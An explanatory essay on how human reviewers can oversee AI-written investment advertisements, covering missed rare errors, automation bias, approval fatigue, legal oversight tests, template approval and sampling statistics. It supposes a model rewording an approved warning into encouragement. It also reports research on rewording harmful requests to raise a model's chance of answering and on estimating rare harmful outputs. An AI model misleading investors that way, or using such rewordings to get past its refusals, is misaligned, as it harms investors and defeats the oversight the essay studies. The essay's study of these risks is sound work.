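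The true number could be much lower or higher, partly because the 200 may not all be misleading in the same way. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If all 200 advertisements left out the fees, the principal would miss 16 at the 92% rate. If they instead had 20 different faults, with ten advertisements each, every fault would appear in only 0.1% of the batch, and the principal might miss 146.

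Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. As targets become rarer, people tend to demand more evidence before they report one, and they may stop searching sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses are motor errors, made when people get so used to answering "absent" that they do it too quickly. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. All of these could affect a principal who has just approved 49 good advertisements in a row.

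Advertisements differ from baggage scans, however, because a principal may look straight at a misleading sentence and not recognise it as misleading, which is a failure of knowledge more than of search. Feedback also matters. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which the effect weakened or disappeared when people did not learn after each answer whether they had been right. In some categorisation tasks, people without feedback even began to count more items as targets. A principal rarely gets prompt feedback, so they might miss fewer misleading advertisements than the 2005 result suggests, or start refusing harmless ones.

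People can still miss many targets without feedback, though. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people to look for two kinds of letter, each present in 10% of the ordinary trials. Without feedback, participants found only 68% of the targets.

Slowing reviewers down may not be enough. Becker and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which neither a forced delay before answering nor showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at eliminated the effect. Having two people search gave mixed results, and using two reviewers would bring the fund's reading time to 667 hours.

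### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer who sees an AI system's suggestion may also trust it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

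These radiologists read the images themselves and could disagree with the suggestions. Expertise helped somewhat, but even the best group misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. A polished advertisement that looks ready to run may influence the principal in a similar way, and probably more strongly if another model has already marked it as compliant.

Repeated approval also brings approval fatigue, which AI companies have described as a vulnerability. In a 2026 post about an automatic mode for its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because most requests are presumably harmless and a user who read each one carefully might approve just as many. The code review data in *Habituation at the Gate* is stronger evidence of fatigue because comments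 fell while approvals rose.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study from 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some of them seem to have stopped approving each step and instead watched the work, stepping in when something looked wrong. That may be better oversight than routinely approving every step, but it works only if the user can step in before the damage is done. A programmer can often undo a bad edit, but it is harder to help an investor who has already bought a fund because of a misleading advertisement.

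### Legal tests of human involvement

Several laws try to distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company could try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click to approve every decision, so in 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities required oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors had the authority and competence, but they would fail this test if, as the former employees said, they never opened the files.

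The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a related problem in 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced credit scores and left each loan decision to the lender. The court held that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So a human decision later in the process doesn't necessarily take the whole process outside Article 22.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that apply the same test of "no meaningful human involvement" as the provisions on law-enforcement data. Under older AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output.

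Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally also requires two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. This is the strictest form of item-by-item approval, and it's practical only when there are few matches. These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

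Most advertisements for an investment fund would fall outside all of these rules because they don't decide anything about a particular person. The broker-dealer can still use the tests to identify what its principal would need: competence, the relevant information, and the authority to refuse in time. But a reviewer with all three could still miss 60 misleading advertisements, and none of the tests specifies how many a reviewer must catch.

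### Can human review make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security. A government agency can adopt an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own, because an employee will supposedly correct its mistakes. When the employee fails to, the blame shifts to them from those who chose the algorithm.

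Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could go ahead. He wrote about governments, but the argument also fits the broker-dealer, which might tolerate a 2% rate of misleading advertisements only because a principal will read them all.

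People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare workers who used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had made the tool show some incorrect scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. However, they dealt with individual calls and had their own information about each one. The study is good evidence that people can oversee an algorithm under those conditions, but weaker evidence that someone reviewing thousands of advertisements can do the same.

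Another reply is that imperfect review is better than none. Sterz and colleagues, who share the worry about legitimizing imperfect systems, respond by specifying the conditions that oversight needs to work. If the broker-dealer would have run all 10,000 advertisements anyway, a principal who stops 140 misleading ones has helped investors. But if the firm would otherwise have dropped the campaign, or had a copywriter produce 50 advertisements by hand, the promise of review allowed the other 60 misleading ones to reach the public. Green's objection is strongest in the second case, and it counts more against relying on untested review than against human review in general.

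### Checking that the review is real

A firm can test its own review process, and some of the data is easy to collect.

**Time per item** is the easiest measure to record. A very short time can show that no proper review took place. For example, 1.2 seconds is too short to review any advertisement longer than a headline. A long time is much weaker evidence of review, because the principal may have been away from the screen. Averages can also mislead. A principal who spends 20 minutes on every tenth advertisement and approves the rest unread will average two minutes per advertisement.

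The firm may also use the measurement to make reviewers hurry. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that Cigna tracked the minutes its doctors spent on decisions. Debby Day, who worked there for nearly 15 years, said that she was catching errors in the files, such as the wrong patient or the wrong body part, and that her bosses told her to work faster. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an evaluation for epilepsy. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial, but it took time that would have counted against her on a measure of speed alone.

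The rejection rate is harder to interpret. If a principal approves all 10,000 advertisements when about 2% are usually misleading, the review isn't working, even though about 98% of the decisions are correct. A high rate of correct decisions therefore shows very little. A 2% rejection rate isn't reassuring by itself either, because the principal may have refused 200 harmless advertisements and approved the 200 misleading ones. The rejection rate should fall if the model improves, but it will also fall if the principal stops paying attention. A minimum quota for rejections would only encourage reviewers to refuse harmless advertisements to meet it.

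What counts as a rejection also depends on the process. At Cigna, the software had already marked the claims for denial, so a high denial rate would not show that the doctors were using their own judgment. A better measure would be how often they overruled the software and how often their decisions were later upheld on appeal or by an independent reviewer.

**Planted errors** come closest to measuring whether a reviewer would catch a real one. Airports in many countries already use them. Becker and colleagues describe a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious guns or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who find one learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

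The broker-dealer could mix 50 advertisements that it knows to be misleading into the 10,000. If the principal refuses 35 of them, the estimated detection rate is 70%. If the principal has also correctly refused 140 of the model's own advertisements, dividing 140 by 0.7 gives an estimate of about 200 misleading ones to begin with, of which about 60 got through. With only 50 planted advertisements, the detection rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%, which would put the number missed between about 30 and 110. The estimate also depends on the planted advertisements being as hard to spot as the model's misleading ones.

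Planting errors can improve the review as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the ordinary trials. They then added 50 trials with feedback, in which a T appeared half the time for some students and every time for the others. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms. In the later experiment with 32 people, adding such trials raised detection from 68% to 76%, mainly by drawing people's eyes towards things that resembled the planted targets.

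Planting faults may train a reviewer to find only the kinds of faults that are planted. In an experiment with 160 people looking for both Ts and Os, those who saw only one of the letters in the planted trials got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the firm plants only advertisements that leave out the fees, the principal may become very good at noticing missing fees, and get an excellent test score, but still overlook charts that begin at the bottom of a market crash. The firm can vary the faults it plants, but only among those it has thought of.

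The evidence for the benefit is also mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method, which used short bursts of frequent targets, also increased false alarms. Someone also has to track the planted advertisements and remove them before the launch, including the 15 that the principal approved.

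## Approving a template

Much of the text in 10,000 advertisements may be repeated. If the advertisements differ only in the reader's first name and the nearest branch, the principal can read one, look through the lists of names and branches, and know as much about the other 9,999 as if they had read them all. They may even know more, because their attention is less likely to drift over one advertisement than over 10,000.

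What the principal approves in this case is a template, a fixed text with slots. Each slot has a set of permitted fillings. A combination takes one filling for each slot, and the firm can forbid particular combinations. Let R be the set of permitted combinations, and let F(a) be the advertisement that results from putting combination a into the fixed text F. If P is the property that the principal wants to establish, such as "not misleading", approval of the template transfers to every output only if:

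P(F(a)) is true for every a in R.

If the principal has established that every permitted combination has the property, it follows that advertisement 7,214, which comes from a permitted combination, has it too, even though the principal never saw it. But the approval covers only the fillings that were on the lists at the time. If the marketing team adds a new line the next day, someone has to check every combination that includes it.

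### True lines that mislead together

The quickest way to check a template is to read each filling by itself. This is enough for some properties. If no line mentions a competitor, for example, no advertisement made from those lines will mention one either. It isn't enough to show that an advertisement is not misleading. Suppose the fund campaign includes these two headlines:

- Returned 18% in 2025
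- Same Managers, Same Strategy

Both are true, and leaving aside the disclosures that any performance figure needs, a principal could reasonably approve either one on its own. Side by side, however, they suggest that the fund will return 18% again because the people and methods behind the result haven't changed.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US broker-dealers, prohibits this suggestion in *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually called Rule 2210. The rule bars communications that "imply that past performance will recur" and requires statements to be clear and not misleading in their context. A principal therefore cannot confirm that a headline complies by reading it on its own, since the same headline may be acceptable in one advertisement and misleading in another.

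In October 2026, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a new exception to FINRA's ban on projecting performance. The exception generally does not extend to communications aimed at a mass audience, according to *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026), so it wouldn't help this campaign.

Leaving out a line can also make an advertisement misleading. Rule 2210 prohibits omitting a material fact if the omission would mislead in context. An advertisement might be acceptable with the line "Past returns may not recur" and unacceptable without it. The principal therefore can't approve only the longest versions and assume the shorter ones are fine.

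### Counting the combinations

Google's responsive search ads are templates of this kind. An advertiser supplies headlines and descriptions, and Google's system assembles them into advertisements and learns which combinations do best for which searches. The current limits, according to Google's *About responsive search ads*, are 15 headlines of up to 30 characters and four descriptions of up to 90. An advertisement can show up to three headlines and two descriptions. Since the order can vary, the number of full-length versions is:

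(15 × 14 × 13) × (4 × 3) = 2,730 × 12 = 32,760

All these versions come from 19 short lines that would fit on one page. The two headlines about the fund's return and its managers appear together in 936 versions, or just under 3%. Those versions could make up a much larger share of what people see, because Google favours the combinations it expects to perform best. The hint of another 18% may attract a lot of clicks.

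Google may show as few as one headline and one description, and counting these shorter versions raises the total to 47,280. Google can create more versions by moving a headline to the start of the description, turning up to two unused headlines into links, or cutting text short. The preview doesn't show every combination, and Google tells advertisers to make sure their lines make sense "individually or in combinations".

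The principal can do something between reading 19 lines and reading 32,760 advertisements:

| What the principal checks | Number of checks | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Each line alone | 19 | 38 minutes |
| Every pair of lines | 171 | 5.7 hours |
| Every group of three lines that can appear together | 965 | 32 hours |
| Every full-length version, ignoring order | 2,730 | 91 hours |
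| Every full-length version, in order | 32,760 | 1,092 hours |

Checking the pairs takes less than a working day and would give the principal a good chance of noticing the problem with the two headlines. It would miss faults that appear only when three lines are combined, and might miss some that depend on which line comes first. The principal could also read a sample of the finished advertisements, though that supports a different kind of conclusion.

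The firm can also permit fewer combinations. Google lets advertisers "pin" a line to a particular position. If the firm pins both headlines to the first position, every advertisement will open with one or the other and none will show both. A risk warning pinned to the first description position will appear every time, whereas one pinned to the second may not. Pinning the warning to the first position also reduces the number of full-length versions from 32,760 to 8,190. Google doesn't recommend pinning for most advertisers, because it leaves fewer lines to match to each search, but a broker-dealer may well accept that limitation.

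### What FINRA requires firms to file again

FINRA has a rule about templates, but it concerns filing with the regulator. A broker-dealer generally has to file advertisements for a specific registered fund with FINRA within ten business days of first using them. Under Rule 2210(c)(7)(B), it doesn't have to file an advertisement based on a template it has already filed if the only changes are more recent statistics or other non-narrative information.

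Since January 2017 the exclusion has also covered some narrative. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-41* lists non-predictive descriptions of market events during the period covered, factual changes in the fund's portfolio, and information from the fund's SEC filings. Before that, a firm that rewrote a sentence about the last quarter's markets had to file the whole fact sheet again. In proposing the change, FINRA (2016) said its staff had found that such updates rarely posed significant risks to investors and that filing them cost more than the staff's review was worth.

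In its answers to frequently asked questions, FINRA gives the example of a company that sells several classes of shares in each of its funds, with a fact sheet for each class. The sheets for a given fund differ only in sales charges, fees and performance. If the company files every sheet for one fund, and its other funds use the same format, it needs to file only one sheet for each of the other funds. A company with 20 funds and five share classes in each would file 24 sheets instead of 100.

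The exclusion separates numbers and past events from predictions. That is a sensible guide to risk, but a new number can make the words around it misleading. Suppose a fact sheet template reads "Another strong year: the fund returned [figure]." The sentence is fair if the figure is 18%. If the figure falls to 1% the next year, the sentence is misleading, yet the exclusion would seem to apply because only a statistic has changed.

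A separate exclusion covers advertisements that a firm has already filed and uses again "without material change". FINRA's answers give several examples of changes that it does not consider material:

- adapting a desktop page for a phone or tablet
- putting a printed advertisement on a website
- changing the colour scheme
- replacing a fund's old name with its new one, if the fund has also changed its name in its SEC filings
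- adding the five-year or ten-year performance figures that SEC rules require once a fund is old enough

A principal may still need to look at a new design. Pale grey text on a white background can make a risk warning almost invisible, and a phone layout can push the fees to the bottom of a long page. FINRA's answer covers "merely" changing the colours, but probably not a change that hides a warning. Rule 2210 allows information in a footnote only if putting it there doesn't make the advertisement harder for investors to understand.

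Neither exclusion removes the need for the firm's own approval. Rule 2210 requires a registered principal to approve each retail communication before the firm uses or files it, a requirement that FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) proposes to replace. The current rule has exceptions, including ones for posts in interactive online forums and material that doesn't promote a product, but none for templates. If anything, the principal should read an unfiled communication more carefully, because FINRA's staff may never see it.

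### Certifying medicines that change on the page

The UK pharmaceutical industry starts from a stricter rule. Its trade association, the ABPI, has a code of practice for promoting prescription medicines to health professionals, which is administered by the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA). The PMCPA's *2024 ABPI Code* (2024) requires a registered doctor or pharmacist (or, for dental products, a dentist) to certify promotional material in its "final form, to which no subsequent amendments will be made". The signatory must not be the person who developed the material, and must certify that they have examined it and believe it to be a fair and truthful account of the medicine. The PMCPA was still applying this edition to complaints it completed in October 2026, according to the case list in its *Clause 8*.

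A company may certify the electronic version of printed material, such as a leaflet, but somebody must then examine and sign the printed copy before anyone uses it.

A website that rearranges itself for each visitor has no final form, so the Code's guidance on "dynamic content" does not require companies to certify every combination. Each item must comply by itself, and the company must consider what may appear around it on the page. The PMCPA's *Guidance about certification* (2016) was stricter, at least in its wording. Under it, companies were to take care that dynamic content met the Code both by itself and in context.

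The current approach is practical, but it doesn't guarantee that approval of the items extends to every combination of them. The certificate covers the separate items and a judgment about how they are likely to appear together. If two acceptable items combine into a misleading page, the signatory may have followed the certification guidance without ever judging that page, but the company's duty not to mislead still applies to it.

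Some slots are harmless enough to ignore. The PMCPA's *Do companies need to certify the final form of all invitations*, which was written under the previous edition of the Code, allows a company to add a name or date to a promotional invitation after certification, because these aren't part of the promotional material. A recipient's name is unlikely to make an invitation misleading. A date could matter if the invitation calls a medicine "new", because the Code bars that word once a medicine has been generally available in the UK for more than 12 months. A certificate can last for two years, so the invitation could still be certified after the medicine can no longer be called "new".

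Two other rules in the Code are useful to template designers. Claims must be accurate when they stand alone, and companies generally shouldn't rely on footnotes to qualify them. If a claim contains its own qualification, software can't separate the two. Companies must also never give a relative risk without the absolute risk. If a drug reduces the risk of a stroke from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000, an advertisement may say that it halves the risk only if it also gives those figures. A company that puts the two facts in separate slots needs a rule to keep them together, which it can avoid by putting both in one sentence.

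These rules keep a claim from losing its qualification, but they do much less to prevent harmful combinations, since "Same Managers, Same Strategy" is accurate by itself.

By contrast, Google's advertising platform Display & Video 360 reviewed every variant of "data-driven creatives", which are display advertisements with many versions. Under the rules in force in 2024, an advertisement could not run until Google had approved all its variants, so one rejected variant held back the others until the advertiser fixed it. The review took about 26 hours, including two for the variants, and restarted whenever the advertiser published an edit.

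This is very close to the formal condition for approving a template. If the fund's campaign had to meet the same rule, with "not misleading" as the test, the 200 bad advertisements would stop the other 9,800 from running, and the firm would have a strong reason to find them. But Google was checking for compliance with its own advertising policies, so even a review of every variant might have passed an advertisement that broke FINRA's rule by leaving out the fund's fees.

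### Letting a model write in one slot

In all these examples, someone could list the possible fillings in advance. Now suppose the fund's advertisement is fixed, approved text with one open slot at the top, where a language model writes a friendly opening sentence for each reader. Google already offers something similar for search ads. According to Google's *Create messaging that reflects your brand*, its text customization setting can use generative AI to write extra headlines and descriptions tailored to people's searches, for advertisers with English-language material in the US and UK.

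The principal can no longer read every possible filling. If the opening sentence has 12 words, with 20 plausible choices for each, there are 20<sup>12</sup>, or about four quadrillion, possible sentences. Reading them at two minutes each would take more than 15 billion years. The set is finite because the slot has a maximum length, but even a complete list wouldn't show which sentences the model will write. That depends on the model, its instructions, the information it has about the reader and, usually, chance. An update to the model can change the likely outputs even if the template stays the same.

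An opening sentence can also mislead without making any claim about the fund. "Retiring soon? Time to stop worrying about money" sounds harmless on its own, but placed above "Returned 18% in 2025", it suggests that the fund is a safe place for retirement savings.

The firm can regain some control by restricting what the model may write. The simplest restriction is a list of banned terms, with software that blocks any advertisement containing a word such as "guaranteed". The principal then knows, without reading them, that none of the 10,000 advertisements contains a banned term. But the filter checks only wording, so it will pass "you can count on it" and block "returns are not guaranteed", a sentence that the firm may want in every advertisement.

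The UK medicines code shows why a longer list doesn't solve this. It prohibits the word "safe" without qualification, along with variations such as "proven safety", and calling a medicine "better" without saying what it is better than. A filter can find these words, but someone still has to judge whether the rest of the sentence properly qualifies "safe" or completes the comparison.

A library of approved claims gives the principal more control, because the model may use only sentences that the principal has already read. The set of fillings is finite again, but the problem of combinations returns. A library of 40 claims, with three in each advertisement, allows 59,280 versions if order matters. It contains only 780 pairs, however, and the principal could check those in 26 hours. The firm can turn the results into rules that software enforces, such as "never show these two claims together"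 or "never show this return without the fees".

This works only if the model copies the claims exactly. Suppose an approved sentence reads "The fund lost money in two of the past ten years", and the model changes it to "The fund made money in eight of the past ten years". If the fund never broke even, both sentences report the same facts, but the change turns a warning to investors into encouragement. A model allowed to rephrase approved claims can therefore undo much of the principal's work without inventing anything.

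Written style rules can govern the text that doesn't come from the library. The firm might tell the model to describe performance only in the past tense, to avoid comparisons unless it names the other product, and to say nothing about the reader's financial future. FINRA's template exclusion similarly requires the narrative about market events to be "non-predictive". Software can check some style rules exactly, such as a maximum sentence length, but others require judgment. "The fund is well positioned for growth" is in the present tense and contains no number, but most readers would take it as a forecast.

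An instruction to the model is also weaker than a check on what it writes. Telling it not to make predictions will probably make them less common, but the principal can't assume that every advertisement complies, so a person or another model has to check the outputs.

With all three kinds of restriction in place, the principal could truthfully say that they have read every factual claim from the library, that the required disclosures always appear, and that no advertisement contains a banned word. The restrictions establish far more than a signature on a campaign plan can, but they don't rule out an unsuitable opening sentence.

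The firm could deal with that more simply by having the model write 50 opening sentences in advance. The principal could read all 50, each above the approved text, in less than two hours and remove any that mislead. The model would then choose the most suitable remaining sentence for each reader. The advertisements would be a little less personal, but the principal would have read every version that could run.

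## Approving a sample

If the firm wants the model to write freely, the principal can still read some of the advertisements and judge the rest by them. This is much quicker than reading all 10,000, and it tests what the model actually wrote. How much the principal learns about the unread advertisements depends on how many they read and how they choose them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a share p of the model's advertisements is misleading, and the principal reads n of them, chosen at random. Each has a probability of 1 − p of being fine, so the probability that all n are fine is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If the principal finds nothing wrong, they can work out how high p could be before such a clean result became surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a probability of 5%:

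(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that after n clean items, one can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can conclude that the risk is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero.

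The calculation changes slightly for a finished batch, because the principal won't read the same advertisement twice. If one advertisement in 10,000 is misleading, a sample of n misses it with a probability of (10,000 − n)/10,000, which falls to 5% only when n reaches 9,500. If there are more misleading advertisements, a smaller sample is enough:

| Misleading advertisements to rule out, with 95% confidence | Advertisements to read, all clean | Time at two minutes each |
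|---|---|---|
| 200 or more | 148 | 4.9 hours |
| 100 or more | 294 | 9.8 hours |
| 10 or more | 2,588 | 86 hours |
| Even one | 9,500 | 317 hours |

Showing that a batch is bad is much easier than showing that it is good. The fund's batch has 200 misleading advertisements, so a sample of 294 would contain about six. If the principal recognised all six, they would know within ten hours that something was wrong, although the total could plausibly be from about 75 to 440. But they would not know where the other 194 were. If all six left out the fees, software could search the rest of the batch for the same omission. Once those advertisements were repaired, the principal would need a new sample, because the old one was drawn before the repair.

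The "95% confidence" means that a batch with 100 or more misleading advertisements would produce a clean sample of 294 at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a batch with a clean sample has a 95% chance of containing fewer than 100, because that chance also depends on what the principal had reason to expect beforehand.

For example, suppose half of the model's earlier batches were clean and half contained 200 misleading advertisements each. A sample of 50 from a bad batch contains no misleading advertisements about 36% of the time, so after a clean sample there is still a 27% chance that the batch is bad. If nine in ten earlier batches were clean, the chance is only 4%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such background information because it is "better to be candid than conservative," even though the simple upper limit looks more cautious.

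### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Manufacturers have made decisions like this for about a century. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling, in which an inspector examines part of a batch and then accepts or rejects all of it. A plan specifies the size of the sample and how many faults it may contain. Under the strictest plans, a single fault is enough to reject the batch.

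An inspector who checks only a sample may pass a bad batch or reject a good one. Statisticians call these the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. Suppose the principal reads 294 advertisements from a batch of 10,000 and rejects the batch if any is misleading. A batch with 100 misleading advertisements will pass about 5% of the time. But if the firm would be content with ten, the plan will also reject 26% of batches with exactly ten.

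The principal could reduce the second risk by reading about 465 advertisements and rejecting the batch only if two or more are misleading. The chance of passing a batch with 100 misleading advertisements stays at 5%, while the chance of rejecting one with ten falls to about 8%. The larger sample takes nearly six more hours to read. The principal will also sometimes find one misleading advertisement, remove it and release the other 9,999.

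A factory's customer can often negotiate the sampling plan or inspect the goods on arrival. The fund's investors have no say in the plan but bear the consumer's risk, and the firm saves money by choosing a looser plan.

Rejecting a batch also achieves less when a replacement is easy to generate. If every batch the model writes contains 100 misleading advertisements, about one batch in 20 will pass, and a firm can keep generating batches until one does. That batch will be as bad as those that failed. *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, 1956) makes the same point about vaccine: if every lot contains one virus particle per litre, so will every lot that passes, however strict the test.

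They proposed considering the manufacturer's record as well as the lot itself. In one of their examples, inspectors release a lot only if it belongs to a run of 20 that have all passed. A broker-dealer could do something similar. Ten weekly batches with 294 clean advertisements in each would total 2,940 and bound the model's overall rate at about 0.1%. A firm that discards failed batches and keeps no record of them would lose this protection.

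### Sampling where the risk is

A simple random sample gives every advertisement the same chance of selection, even if some are much more likely to mislead. If 2,000 of the 10,000 mention the fund's past returns, a random sample of 294 will include only about 59 of them. The principal can instead divide the batch into groups, or strata, and take a random sample from each, with larger samples from the riskier groups.

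If there are 20 misleading advertisements and all of them are among the 2,000 that mention past returns, a simple random sample of 294 has a 45% chance of including at least one. If the principal instead reads 194 of those 2,000 and 100 of the other 8,000, the chance rises to 87% with no extra reading. But if the principal has guessed wrong and all 20 are among the other 8,000, the chance falls to 22%, which is a good reason to keep sampling the group that looks safe.

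The firm must be able to group the advertisements without reading them all, for example by whether the text contains a percentage sign or by the age of the intended audience. It could also sample more heavily from advertisements that it expects many people to see. To estimate the fault rate for the whole batch, it must then weight each group by its actual size. Otherwise, sampling risky advertisements more heavily will make the fault rate look higher than it is.

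### When a clean sample misleads

All these figures assume that the principal reviews a random sample of the advertisements. The first 294 the model wrote may all be for the same audience, and if the marketing team chooses the sample, it may pick its favourites. The easiest fix is to number the advertisements and have software draw numbers at random once the batch is complete. Even then, the sample represents the batch and not what people see, which may be worse if the delivery system shows misleading advertisements more often.

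The figures also assume that the principal will recognise any misleading advertisement they read. If they miss 30% of them, a clean sample of 294 rules out a total of about 143 or more misleading advertisements, rather than 100 or more. If they never notice when a chart begins at the bottom of a market crash, no sample is large enough to reveal that fault.

Vaccine testing failed in this way in 1955. Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed over 250 cases of polio, many of them paralytic, to vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories. *Time* magazine reported that the US Public Health Service had concluded that six lots contained infective amounts of live virus, which escaped detection because of "fundamental weaknesses" in the Service's own safety tests. Cornfield and his co-authors began their calculations by assuming an ideal test that detects even a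 single virus particle. A clean result from a less sensitive test is much weaker evidence of safety.

The remaining assumption is that the source of the advertisements stays the same. If all 10,000 exist before the principal draws the sample, later changes to the model can't affect them. But many systems write each advertisement just before somebody sees it. In that case, the principal is judging later advertisements by a sample of earlier ones, and the inference holds only while the model, its instructions and the mix of readers stay the same.

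Even a small change of wording can matter a great deal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the other models they were testing. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". The second wording was the worst of the 25, and requests for harmful material may be unusually sensitive to wording, but a person could easily consider the two questions equivalent.

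For the fund, the description of the audience is part of the instruction. If the marketing team changes "people in their thirties" to "people about to retire" after the principal has signed, the model is working from an instruction whose output the principal never sampled. Changing to a new version of the model also means that the principal hasn't sampled the current output. The firm can still use the old sample as background, but it needs a new sample before it can claim the same confidence.

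### Failures too rare to sample

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Suppose the firm improves its model until only one advertisement in 100,000 is misleading, and then expands to ten million advertisements. About 100 of them will be misleading. To establish a rate that low, the principal would need to read around 300,000 advertisements and find none misleading, which would take about 10,000 hours.

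Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, showed with small models that other methods can estimate such rates better than plain sampling. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, then used a small test to forecast failures in much larger ones. Their method relies on the fact that a single answer reveals little about a request. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a small probability of answering it. They measured this probability, p, for each request and converted it into a score:

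s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set, suggests that the highest score among n requests should often grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

s<sub>max</sub>(n) ≈ A + B × ln n

The researchers fitted A and B to the ten highest scores in the small test, extended the line to a larger n, and converted the result back into a probability.

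In tests on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, the method used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the forecast is one in 1,000, the true figure could be one in 100. The method's forecasts for the riskiest request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler alternative.

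To use this method, the broker-dealer could treat each audience description as a request, have the model write many advertisements for each, and estimate how often they mislead. That would be too many advertisements for a person to read, so an AI judge would have to classify them, and its mistakes would affect the forecast. Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests resemble the ones in the test. They did not study what happens when the mix changes.

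Later methods make failures more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, and then gave each answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average across all sampled answers estimates the original model's failure rate. This method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which a broker-dealer that rents a model from another company may not have.

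Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model with extra training to write secure code. In their main example, 2,000 attempts typically produced no failures with or without the extra training. By the rule of three, this puts both rates below about 0.15% but can't show whether the training helped.

The researchers reversed the effect of the training and pushed the model past its original state until it failed often. They measured the failure rate there, used the probabilities of the failed outputs to calculate how quickly the rate was changing, and extrapolated back to the trained model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs and a larger unlabelled set, they could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, but one was about eight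 times too low. All the tests used one small model and short pieces of code.

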